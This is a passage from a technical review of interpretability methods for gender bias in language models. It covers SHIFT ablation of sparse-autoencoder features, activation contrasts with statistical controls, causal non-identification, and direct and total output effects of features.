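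Attribution identified 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features (82%) and 43 of the Gemma features (93%) irrelevant to the profession, and SHIFT removed them all by setting them to zero. The accuracies measure the effect of removing the whole set, so they are not evidence that any single feature caused the bias.

As an optional last step, they retrained the classification head on the same biased biographies with the features still removed. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

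| Change to the classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Remove random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrain the head | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
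| Remove features chosen using the balanced set | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Remove neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Classify by similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Train on the balanced set | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

A little algebra makes these figures easier to read. Let s be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, and c the accuracy on female professors and male nurses, who break it. A correct answer about someone who fits the pattern also matches their gender, while a correct answer about someone who breaks it does not. So

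profession accuracy = (s + c) / 2

gender accuracy = (s + 1 − c) / 2

For the original Pythia classifier, this gives s = 99.3% and c = 24.5%. The classifier was almost always right about people who fit the pattern, but it put about three quarters of the others in the profession that matched their gender. After SHIFT, the two accuracies were 92.5% and 84.5%, and the gap between them fell from 75 percentage points to 8. Retraining reduced the gap to 4 points.

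SHIFT did more damage in Gemma, where accuracy on people who fit the pattern fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, so either some of the removed features helped to identify professions or the head had come to rely on them. Retraining on the biased biographies restored accuracy to 97.4%. The head did not relearn its old shortcut, presumably because too little information about gender remained in the activations.

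Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control because most SAE features are inactive on any given text. Random features with equally high attribution scores would have been a stricter control. A comparison with automatic selection gives better evidence that people can choose features well. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the features that contributed most to gender accuracy and removed those instead. In Pythia, automatic selection gave the same profession accuracy as human selection but lower worst-group accuracy. In Gemma, it did slightly better on both. However, the people who read the features had designed the test and knew that gender was the unwanted signal, so the experiment does not show that they would have noticed a signal they did not expect.

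Marks and colleagues also compared SHIFT with an adapted version of concept bottleneck probing, which needs no SAE. In this method, a person specifies what the classifier should use by choosing keywords, rather than recognising what it should not use as in SHIFT. The 20 keywords relate to the two professions and include "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "faculty". The method measures how similar a biography's representation is to each keyword's and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers alone. In Gemma, its accuracy was 90.2% for profession and at chance for gender. Its profession accuracy was well above SHIFT's before retraining and slightly below SHIFT's after retraining.

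### The neuron baseline

Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons as well, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One high-scoring neuron appeared to activate at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly throughout any sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether such a neuron detected gender or profession.

Marks and colleagues also selected neurons using the balanced set instead of human judgement, which gave this method an unfair advantage because SHIFT never sees that set's labels. They found the neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy and set 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma to their average values, to match the numbers of features. In Pythia, accuracy on people who break the pattern rose from 24.5% to only 52.3%, compared with 84.5% after SHIFT. In Gemma, it fell from 35.8% to 30.8%, so the classifier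 relied on gender more than before. They explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also help to identify the profession.

This is good evidence that a small set of features can separate gender from profession better than an equally small set of neurons. But comparing equal numbers may not be fair. In the same study, about 100 units from Pythia's feature circuits explained most of its performance at choosing singular or plural verbs, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The 100 units include whole error terms, which overstates the features' advantage. Still, if a neuron typically accounts for less of an effect than a feature does, 55 neurons may be too few. The "neurons" also include residual stream coordinates, so the result is weaker evidence about true MLP neurons.

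### Features that detect "she"

Many of the features on the Pythia list detect gendered pronouns or names, so the task may be too easy. An SAE that only recognised particular tokens could still pass, so the experiment would not show that features capture anything more abstract about gender.

Researchers who reran the Pythia experiment found evidence for this objection. Ten of the 55 removed features belong to the SAE on the word embeddings, where the model has looked up each token but has not yet used its context. Removing only those ten raised profession accuracy to 85.6% and worst-group accuracy to 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% achieved by removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

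These results also show that dividing credit for an effect among features can be misleading. Starting from 61.9%, removing the ten embedding features gains about 24 points and removing the other 45 gains about 22, but removing all 55 gains only about 27. This heavy overlap would be expected if the later features get most of their information from the embedding features, because removing either group would then block much of the same signal.

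The same researchers then removed the bias without an SAE. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on the remaining text. With the classification head at layer 1 of Pythia, it reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5%, so the simple method is not better at every layer. With a different model, a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7%, so the task hardly requires a language model.

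The researchers who raised the objection consider Bias in Bios, like other simple datasets, a poor test bed for SHIFT, but they do not conclude that the method itself is bad. They would prefer tasks in which the unwanted signal is not carried by particular words, and would want SHIFT to beat simpler tools such as deleting tokens. They reran SHIFT only on Pythia, but expect their criticism to apply to Gemma too because it concerns the dataset.

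The kind of gender information that SHIFT removed matters as much to an explanation of gender bias as the difficulty of the task. A biography that contains "she" states the person's gender, so the features that detect such words carry factual gender. The classifier learned to infer a profession from that gender because the experimenters had made its training set biased. The bias gap concerns the opposite inference, from an occupation to a pronoun, and an association that the language model learned from ordinary text.

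Deleting every trace of gender is reasonable for a classifier that should ignore it, but it would be a crude way to edit a model that writes text. In the invented model, removing all features that detect gendered words would probably shrink the factual gap along with the bias gap. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) reports a more selective result in Gemma-2-9B, where ablating sets of features reduced bias without impairing the recognition of demographic groups.

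### Later work on finding and removing bias features

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a test for SAEs. An SAE scores well if removing its gender features makes the biased classifier more accurate. A language model can judge the features instead of a person, and it rated most of the selected ones interpretable. The original SHIFT experiment attached SAEs throughout the model, but with newer designs a single SAE gave good results.

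*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another version of the test, in which nobody has to read the features to select them. It trains a second classifier to predict gender, ranks the features by their attribution to that classifier's answer, and sets a fixed number of the highest-ranking ones to zero. This is quick and repeatable, but it needs gender labels, which the original method was designed to do without. The ranking also favours any feature that helps predict gender, so the method cannot distinguish a feature for stereotypes from one that detects "she".

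Hegde's 2024 workshop paper, *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs*, makes a broader case for SAEs, presenting them as useful both for finding the parts of a model that induce gender bias and for reducing the bias. Hegde argues mainly that SAEs allow more targeted edits without extensive retraining or specialised datasets, whereas fine-tuning and steering can be effective but often require substantial changes to data and a lot of computation.

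The saving applies only to someone who already has a suitable SAE. Marks and colleagues list the large amount of compute initially needed to train SAEs as a limitation of their method, though published collections such as Gemma Scope let many users skip that training. Hegde's abstract calls the approach promising but gives no figures for how far the bias fell or what else changed, so it can't be used to compare the method with fine-tuning or neuron editing.

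Work on race suggests that finding a bias with features may be easier than removing it. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases* (2025) examined language models on clinical tasks. SAEs helped identify cases where a model relied inappropriately on a patient's demographics. Steering with the features reduced bias in simple settings but helped only marginally on realistic clinical tasks. The result may not carry over to gender, but it is a reason to doubt that success in tests involving nurses and professors predicts success in practice.

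### A male default in Gemma-2-2B

The informal post *Micro-experiment* applied attribution to next-word prediction instead of a classifier. It used the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young" with Gemma-2-2B. As expected, the most likely nouns were words such as "man" and "boy" for John and "woman" and "girl" for Mary. The post then built an attribution graph for each prompt, which maps how features in the model raise or lower one another's activations on the way to the output.

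The author looked at every feature that raised the activation of the output feature by at least 1.0 and judged which ones concerned gender. Excluding error terms, gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of that behind "man". Other contributing features related to "young" or to people in general. Most of the gender features were in the last four to six of the model's 26 layers. This is compatible with the finding that embedding features matter most in the Pythia classifier, because a model can detect "she" at the start of its computation but has to select "man" or "woman" near the end.

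Steering produced a similar asymmetry. Steering the group of female features by a factor of −0.1 was enough to change the output from "woman" to "man", but steering the male group by −0.5 or even −1.0 did not produce a female noun. The author concludes that Gemma treats people as male by default and that female features have to be active to change this, and guesses that this default arose because the training text mentions men more often.

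This interpretation is consistent with the slight general preference for "he" that Limisiewicz and colleagues measured in three Llama models. However, that preference is separate from the bias gap, so female features could be necessary for predicting the word "woman" without contributing to the difference in the model's gender predictions for nurses and mechanics. The prompts also do not mention any occupations, so the experiment does not test occupational stereotypes.

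It also covered only one model and one pair of names. The author was unsure that the percentages were the best measure and offered another, by which gender features contributed 2.4 times as much activation to "woman" as to "man". The steering results are hard to compare because the two groups may contain different numbers of features with different strengths, so the same factor may steer the model more strongly with one group than with the other. Strengthening the male features by 0.5 made the model describe John as "a young, energetic cat", which suggests that interventions of this size can affect more than gender.

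The author called quick checks in other languages suggestive at best. Gemma favoured male nouns after a German and a French prompt and female nouns after a Spanish one, but a reader pointed out that "ein junger" in the German prompt already requires a masculine noun. A more direct test would use many English prompts with no cue to gender, such as "The visitor was a young". If maleness is the default, Gemma should favour "man" there even though few gender features are active.

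## Testing whether a unit responds to gender: activation contrasts

If a feature carries the stereotype that nurses are women, it should be more active after "The nurse said that" than after "The mechanic said that". An activation contrast is the difference between a unit's average activations on two matched sets of prompts. Measuring one only requires running the model and recording activations. A large contrast is evidence that the unit is a marker, if the two sets do not also differ in some other way, such as topic or word frequency.

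### Measuring the contrast

The experimenter puts every occupation into the same sentence templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ laughed because", so the two sets of prompts differ only in the occupation.

The next choice is which token to record the activation at. A feature that only recognises the word "nurse" will produce a contrast if the activation is recorded at "nurse". The final token, "that", is the same in every prompt, so any difference there must come from the occupation, through attention. This is also where the model predicts the pronoun. Counting positions from the end keeps prompts aligned when a long word such as "receptionist" takes up several tokens. But a feature may contribute at the occupation and be inactive by the end of the prompt, so it is safer to measure both positions and report them separately.

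The scale of activations varies from feature to feature, which makes raw differences hard to compare. A common remedy is Cohen's d, which divides the difference in means by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (ā₁ − ā₂) / s, with s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here ā₁ and ā₂ are the average activations on the two sets, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of observations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A high d means that activations on the two sets overlap little, but the activation may still not matter to the model, since a feature with tiny but very consistent activations can have a high d.

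An SAE may contain 16,384 features. Even if all of them were unrelated to gender, about 820 could still pass a test at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits these false discoveries by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m. The experimenter keeps the first k features. Under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the kept features are false discoveries on average.

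The number of occupations also limits what a test can detect. Twenty templates with ten occupations on each side give 400 prompts, but two prompts about nurses are not independent evidence about stereotypes. A fairer test shuffles the labels "female-stereotyped" and "male-stereotyped" among the 20 occupations. There are 184,756 ways to do this, so even a feature that separates the groups perfectly cannot have a one-sided p-value below about 1 in 185,000. No feature could pass the Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg and requires a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 1 in 328,000. Eleven occupations on each side would be enough for a feature that separates the groups perfectly to pass.

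Features at the top of a ranking are partly there by luck, so their contrasts tend to shrink on new prompts. The experimenter should therefore select features with some professions and templates and measure them with others. Yu and Ananiadou picked their 18 neurons with a single template, then also tested the edit on other wordings, such as "The profession of a man/woman is". This guards against neurons that depend on one phrase, but not against those that depend on particular professions.

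The closest published contrast for gender is in Fuentes and Mueller (2026), *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They took 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations and added "For reference, I'm a woman" or "I'm a man", with or without the user's profession. They then measured how far the model's state at the last token pointed in an "expertise" direction, computed as the average state on sentences by self-described experts minus the average on sentences by novices. As a check, they also compared groups that should differ, and adults did score higher than children.

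Fuentes and Mueller's abstract lists gender among the attributes that influence the score, but the difference between men and women was not significant when averaged over all occupations. The check on age makes this null result more informative. They also found demographic differences that appeared only in particular occupations, which an average can hide. Testing each occupation separately multiplies the number of comparisons, so it needs the same kind of correction as testing many features.

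### Controls for other explanations

A contrast between "nurse" and "mechanic" has several possible explanations, and each predicts different results on other prompts.

| What the unit responds to | Contrast between "nurse" and "mechanic" | Contrast between "the woman" and "the man" | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stereotype | Large | Near zero | Activation follows the stereotype across many occupations |
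| Female words | Near zero | Large | Active on "her" and "sister" |
| Femaleness from any source | Large | Large | Also active on names such as "Mary" |
| A topic, such as health care | Large | Near zero | Active on "surgeon", inactive on "secretary" |
| Word frequency | Depends on the word lists | Near zero if the two words are equally common | Disappears when the lists have equal frequency |

Testing a unit on explicit gender words helps separate the first three explanations. A stereotype feature should respond to "nurse" but not to "woman" or "sister", while a plain female-word feature should do the reverse. The selection rules in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* accept only explicit indicators of gender, so they could miss a stereotype feature.

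*Names* fall between the two, because "Mary" strongly indicates gender but doesn't mean "female". *Observable Propagation* (2023) reports that a model given a traditionally gendered name used the same internal directions to predict pronouns and likely occupations. This suggests that a unit active on "Mary" could be involved in either prediction, but the evidence is slim because the analysis used a single pair of prompts to trace the relevant parts of the model.

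*Neutral occupations* provide a baseline for the contrast. A unit may be more active than usual on "nurse" or less active than usual on "mechanic", and the difference between the two activations isn't enough to tell which. Including occupations across the full range of stereotypes also allows a regression like the one Limisiewicz and colleagues applied to model outputs. Here the regression would predict the unit's activation, with separate weights for stereotype and factual gender.

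*Word frequency* matters if one list contains rarer words, because a unit that responds to common words would then show a contrast. Rare words also tend to split into more tokens. The experimenter can choose occupations with similar frequencies and token counts, or add both to the regression.

Grammatical role is another difference to remove. If nurses were usually the subject of the test sentences and mechanics the object, the contrast would mix the effects of role and stereotype. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that models tended to associate female pronouns, more than male ones, with the participant rather than the person with the occupation, such as the customer in a sentence about a mechanic and a customer.

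Work on reasoning features shows that contrasts can mislead without such controls. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features by Cohen's d between their activations on step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

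For 248 of the remaining features, Ma and colleagues used a language model to write counterexamples. Some were passages that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that might not activate it. None of the features met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict enough that a feature could track reasoning fairly well and still fail it, but the results show that a feature can have a high d while responding to little more than words such as "wait".

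They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. An SAE incurs a small sparsity penalty for representing a cue that always appears in the same form, and a larger one for representing something that takes many forms. Their proof covers an idealised SAE, but the argument plausibly applies to gender. An SAE may represent "she" and "her" more readily than a stereotype about nurses, because the pronouns recur in the same form while the stereotype can take many.

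Both tests are easy to apply to gender. One can insert "her" or "hospital" into sentences that mention no occupation and see whether the supposed stereotype feature activates. One can also replace "the nurse" with "the person who changed the bandages on the ward" and see whether the feature stays active.

### The contrast in the invented model

In the invented model, the suspected feature F has these average activations at the last token.

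| Prompts given to the invented model | Average activation of F | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Female-stereotyped occupations | 3.0 | |
| Male-stereotyped occupations | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| "the woman" | 5.5 | |
| "the man" | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The occupational contrast is large. If the pooled standard deviation were 1.3, for example, d would be 2.0. F's contrast on explicit gender words is twice as large, so F is not a stereotype feature, which would be about as active after "the woman" as after "the man". An experimenter who tested only occupations might have mistaken it for one.

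The simplest explanation is that F tracks how strongly the model represents someone as female, whether that information comes from a word's meaning or from a stereotype. If F responded only to female words, it would have been equally inactive after both groups of occupations.

The stereotype could still influence the pronoun through F. The model might infer from "nurse" that the person is probably a woman, represent this with F, and then use F to choose "she". Alternatively, F might become active alongside another feature that alone causes the model to choose "she". These four averages are compatible with both possibilities, and more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

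### Why a contrast cannot establish a causal role

Suppose two features always have the same activation, but only the second affects the model's output. The first will predict the output on every prompt, but changing it alone won't affect the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write this example as H = (X, X), where H is the model's activation and its two coordinates are always equal.

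Suppose two coordinates of a model's activations, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every prompt, and the model's output is x₂. Adding 1 to x₁ alone doesn't change the output, although a straight line fitted to the output against x₁ has a slope of 1, which suggests the output would rise by 1. A second model whose output is x₁ would have the same activations and outputs on every prompt, but adding 1 to x₁ would raise its output by 1. One therefore could not tell from any statistic computed from the activations and outputs which model produced them.

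Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Natural prompts produce only some of the states that a model could be in, while steering or ablation can move it to a state that no prompt produces. Let g(x) be the output for state x, and let p be one of the states that prompts produce. A second function agrees with g on all such states:

g′(x) = g(x) + ζ · (x − p)

The vector ζ is orthogonal to every difference between states that prompts produce, so the added term is zero on all those states. But if an intervention changes the state by ū on average, its average effects under g and g′ differ by ū · ζ. Unless ū is a linear combination of the differences that prompts produce, one can choose ζ to give the average effect under g′ any size and either sign. In the two-feature example, ζ = (1, −1) changes the output from x₂ to x₁.

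This non-identification result applies to correlations, regression slopes and differences in mean activation, and it assumes that nothing else is known about how the model responds. Researchers who have the model's weights can learn more by computing gradients. One backward pass per prompt gives the attribution of a specified intervention.

Guo and colleagues then ask how far a prediction from observation can be from the attribution. Their observational prediction comes from a probe, a straight line fitted to the output against a feature's score. The score measures how far the model's state at the last token points in the feature's decoder direction. The gap splits exactly into three terms:

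probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The *Stein residual* compares the slope of the line fitted across prompts with the model's sensitivity at each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The two can differ when the response is curved. If the activation is either −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at both points is 3.

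The *omitted-variable term* compares what the intervention changes with everything that tends to change along with the feature across prompts. It accounts for the whole gap in the H = (X, X) example. For gender, the word "nurse" may activate F together with features for hospitals and care work, and a probe on F would include their effects on the pronoun in F's estimated effect.

The *edit–gradient covariance* measures whether the intervention makes larger changes on the prompts where the model is more sensitive. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but it can be large for ablation because ablation removes more where the feature is more active.

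### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. None of their eleven tasks, which include naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, is about gender. The closest is giving a named person's occupation, which tests factual recall.

The starting features came from a statistical pipeline that used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The median attribution was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model, so the probe typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 22 to 36. Correcting for a search over many features reduces chance associations, but it does not show that the remaining associations are causal.

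The attributions closely matched the results of small steering steps but were less reliable for large ones. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, most attributions for the selected features were off by more than half.

The researchers also ablated features one at a time. When an ablation changed the output, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there. A contrast measured only at the last token also misses features that are active only at earlier tokens.

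Averaging over all positions almost removed this problem. But the resulting predictions still had the opposite sign from the attribution in 16–54% of cases, so the choice of token explains only part of the gap.

The study also gives a practical reason to match prompts closely. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only if they had the same task, correct answer and length in tokens. When they pooled prompts that differed in answer and length, those differences typically accounted for 63–82% of the probe's slope. In a gender test, an occupation list with more multi-token words on one side could similarly produce a contrast because of the difference in length.

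### Ranking features by their activations

A contrast does not measure the effect of changing a feature, so the feature with the largest contrast may not be the most useful one to change. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the pipeline ranked first raised this to 35.3%, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

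Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They steered models to reduce toxicity, change sentiment, or resolve conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt. They chose features using four activation statistics, including the difference in mean activation. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, steering usually improved at first and then levelled off or got worse.

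They also built 32 mixed sets, each combining the top 50 features with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of these sets worked better than the original top 100. A few would probably outperform it by chance even if the ranking contained no information in this range, but then the exact ranking would still be a poor guide to which features steer best.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. One may score high and another low even though both steer effectively. Their method therefore takes high-ranking features and adds others with similar decoder directions. In Llama 2 7B, adding these features raised the success rate at reducing toxicity from 80.8% to 85.3% when they ranked features by mean difference. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose only from 73.77% to 73.79%,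 and most gains in the study were below two percentage points.

Finding similar features cannot correct a poor initial choice. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, a feature described as "medical test results and their implications" ranked third by mean difference. The similar features that the method found for it concerned punctuation and the names of notable people. This task does not involve gender, but a search for stereotype features could also select a medical feature by mistake if the female-stereotyped prompts mentioned hospitals more often.

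### What contrasts are still good for

Contrasts remain useful for finding candidate units because they don't require choosing an output to explain. A unit with a large attribution may help the model produce any pronoun, as the general neurons in Llama-7B do. Unlike attribution, a contrast shows whether the unit's activation also differs between "nurse" and "mechanic". Liu and colleagues also keep the activation statistics as a coarse filter, because features that rank high on them are on average more likely to be effective.

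Activation contrasts can also rule out some explanations. If a feature is inactive at every token of every test prompt, ablating it by setting it to zero cannot change the bias gap on those prompts. If a unit has identical activations at every token of two matched prompts, it cannot carry the difference between them, although ablating it could still change the bias gap by making later layers more or less sensitive to the occupation. Equal average activations at the last token are much weaker evidence, because the activations may differ at other tokens.

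One strong marker does not rule out others. *The Birth of Bias* (2022), a study of an LSTM with a dominant gender unit, compared classifiers that predicted a word's gender from that unit alone, from all the other units, and from every unit. The same comparison would be useful for F. If the other features predict stereotypical gender just as well without F, removing F may still leave the model with the information it needs to choose "she" after "nurse".

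## Testing whether a unit pushes the output

A feature that is more active after "nurse" than after "mechanic" contributes to the bias gap only if its activation affects the pronoun. Output-push tests measure that effect in two ways. The *direct push* is how much a unit adds to the logits of "she" and "he", calculated from the model's weights. The *total effect* is how much the output changes when the model is run with the unit strengthened or weakened, including changes that pass through later layers.

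### Calculating the direct push

To get the logit of a possible next token, a transformer takes the dot product of its final state and that token's output vector. Feature i adds its activation times its decoder direction vᵢ to the state. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, each unit of activation therefore changes the log-odds of "she" against "he" by

direct push = vᵢ · (u_she − u_he)

where u_she and u_he are the output vectors of the two pronouns. For an MLP neuron, its column of W₂ takes the place of vᵢ. The calculation needs no prompts, so it is a cheap way to rank a whole dictionary.

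Instead of subtracting, researchers often list the tokens that a feature promotes most, a technique called the logit lens. This list may not show whether the feature favours one pronoun over the other. A feature that promotes both pronouns equally may have "she" near the top of its list even though its direct push is zero, and a feature whose list contains only hospital words may still favour "she" slightly.

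A feature's direct contribution to a gap is its direct push multiplied by its activation contrast at the last token. In the invented model, the suspected feature F has a direct push of 0.10.

| Gap in the invented model | Size of gap | Contrast of F | Direct contribution of F | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias gap (occupations) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 9.3% |
| Factual gap ("the woman" and "the man") | 8.0 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 6.5% |

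F adds 3.0 × 0.10 = 0.30 to the log-odds after female-stereotyped occupations and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 after male-stereotyped ones, a difference of 0.26. Despite its large contrast, F directly accounts for less than a tenth of the 2.80 bias gap. To account for the whole gap, F would need a push of about 1.08 per unit of activation. The other 2.54 comes through other routes, which may include later layers that respond to F.

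A large push is not enough either. A feature with a push of 1.0 but a contrast of 0.05 would directly contribute only 0.05 to the gap.

### What normalisation changes

Before computing logits, a model normalises its final state. The Llama and Gemma models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate by r, the root mean square of all the coordinates, and multiplies it by a learned gain g. The direct push on a given prompt is then

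direct push = (g ⊙ vᵢ) · (u_she − u_he) / r

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gain is the same for every prompt, so one can include it in the output vectors once. But r varies between prompts. If 0.10 is F's push at the average r, a prompt with an r one quarter larger would reduce it to 0.08. Recording r while measuring the contrast solves this problem.

A harder problem is that changing a feature also changes r, which rescales everything else in the state. This hardly matters for small changes. But if an experimenter adds enough along some direction, just before the final normalisation, to double r, every other contribution to the log-odds halves. In the invented model, the bias gap would fall from 2.8 to 1.4 even if the added direction had nothing to do with gender.

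Published logit-lens work usually normalises the decoder direction separately from the rest of the state. Liu and Deng (2026) do this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* and acknowledge that it is an approximation, because normalisation is not linear. The result is adequate for ranking the tokens a feature promotes, but it does not give the size of the push on a real prompt, which depends on that prompt's r.

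### Do the weights predict what happens?

Liu and Deng checked their calculations against a running model. They looked for features whose ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and embedding, and whose push was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria, but in Gemma-2-9B the share ranged from 50.5% with loose cut-offs to 10.0% with strict ones.

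Liu and Deng then ablated up to 100 of these features in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each feature on the prompt where it was most active and measured the change in the logit of the token it promoted most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a comparison feature with no coherent list of tokens changed the same logit by a median of 0.02 to 0.13.

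This is good evidence that a clear token list reflects a real effect. However, Liu and Deng compared only the sizes of the changes, and a test of gender bias would also have to compare their signs. They also chose the most favourable prompt for each feature. The comparison features had decoder directions of similar length and were active at the same token, but Liu and Deng do not describe matching how active they were, so some of the difference may come from the tested features being more active.

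The weights also reveal indirect effects, which a test for direct pushes would miss. Liu and Deng identified features that should make a token attract more attention in the next layer. Removing one of these features typically changed the attention its token received by 9 to 37 times as much as removing a matched feature did. A feature active at "nurse" might similarly increase how much information about the nurse reaches the end of the prompt, and so affect the pronoun without pushing it directly.

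### Running the model with the feature changed

To capture such effects, an experimenter changes the feature's activation by some amount δ and lets the rest of the model run:

total effect = L(h + δvᵢ) − L(h)

Here h is the state at the SAE's layer and L is the resulting log-odds of "she" against "he". Dividing by δ gives the effect per unit, which one can compare with the direct push. If the total effect is much larger than the direct push, later layers amplify the feature's contribution. If it has the opposite sign, they more than cancel that contribution. The two measures should agree closely for a feature after the last layer, because only normalisation remains.

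The result also depends on which token δvᵢ is added to. Adding it at the last token leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so the result is comparable with the direct push. Adding it at "nurse" tests whether attention carries the change forward to the pronoun. Adding it at every token combines the two effects and also changes how the model processes the rest of the sentence.

The scores that Arad and colleagues used to compare markers and levers both start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most, according to the logit lens. For the *input score*, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, note the token with the highest activation in each, and calculate

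input score = share of those tokens that are on the list of 20

For the *output score*, which takes only one run of the model per feature, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

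output score = P with the feature strengthened − P without

An output score near 1 means strengthening the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next. The "primary" feature described earlier had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the hair feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Searching for a gender feature by its activations is therefore likely to favour early layers, where features seldom push the output in an obvious way.

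Even the few features that scored high on both did not behave quite as expected. One had "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", a word that often follows "contact". A gender feature could similarly promote words that go with "she" rather than the pronoun itself.

### How much does filtering by output score help?

Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. Texts steered with the remaining features contained about 0.4 more of the feature's own tokens on average. With a threshold of 0.9, the average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 tokens per text. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The result is partly due to the method, because the selection score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list.

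AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It rates steered text on whether the text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives the combined scores for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
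| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their filtered features scored two to three times as high as the published scores. Compared with their own rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher than the published results because it sampled different instructions or the language model grading the text was inconsistent. A plain request in the prompt still scored about twice as high as the filtered features.

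For gender, the output score should use the change in log-odds between the two pronouns instead of P, because a feature that made both pronouns more likely could score well on P. The prompt "In my experience," should also be replaced with one that mentions another person, such as "The visitor said that".

### Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early test of whether steering single features changes measured social bias. Anthropic had trained an SAE with millions of features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It chose 29 features that seemed related to social bias or political ideology and steered with each one separately.

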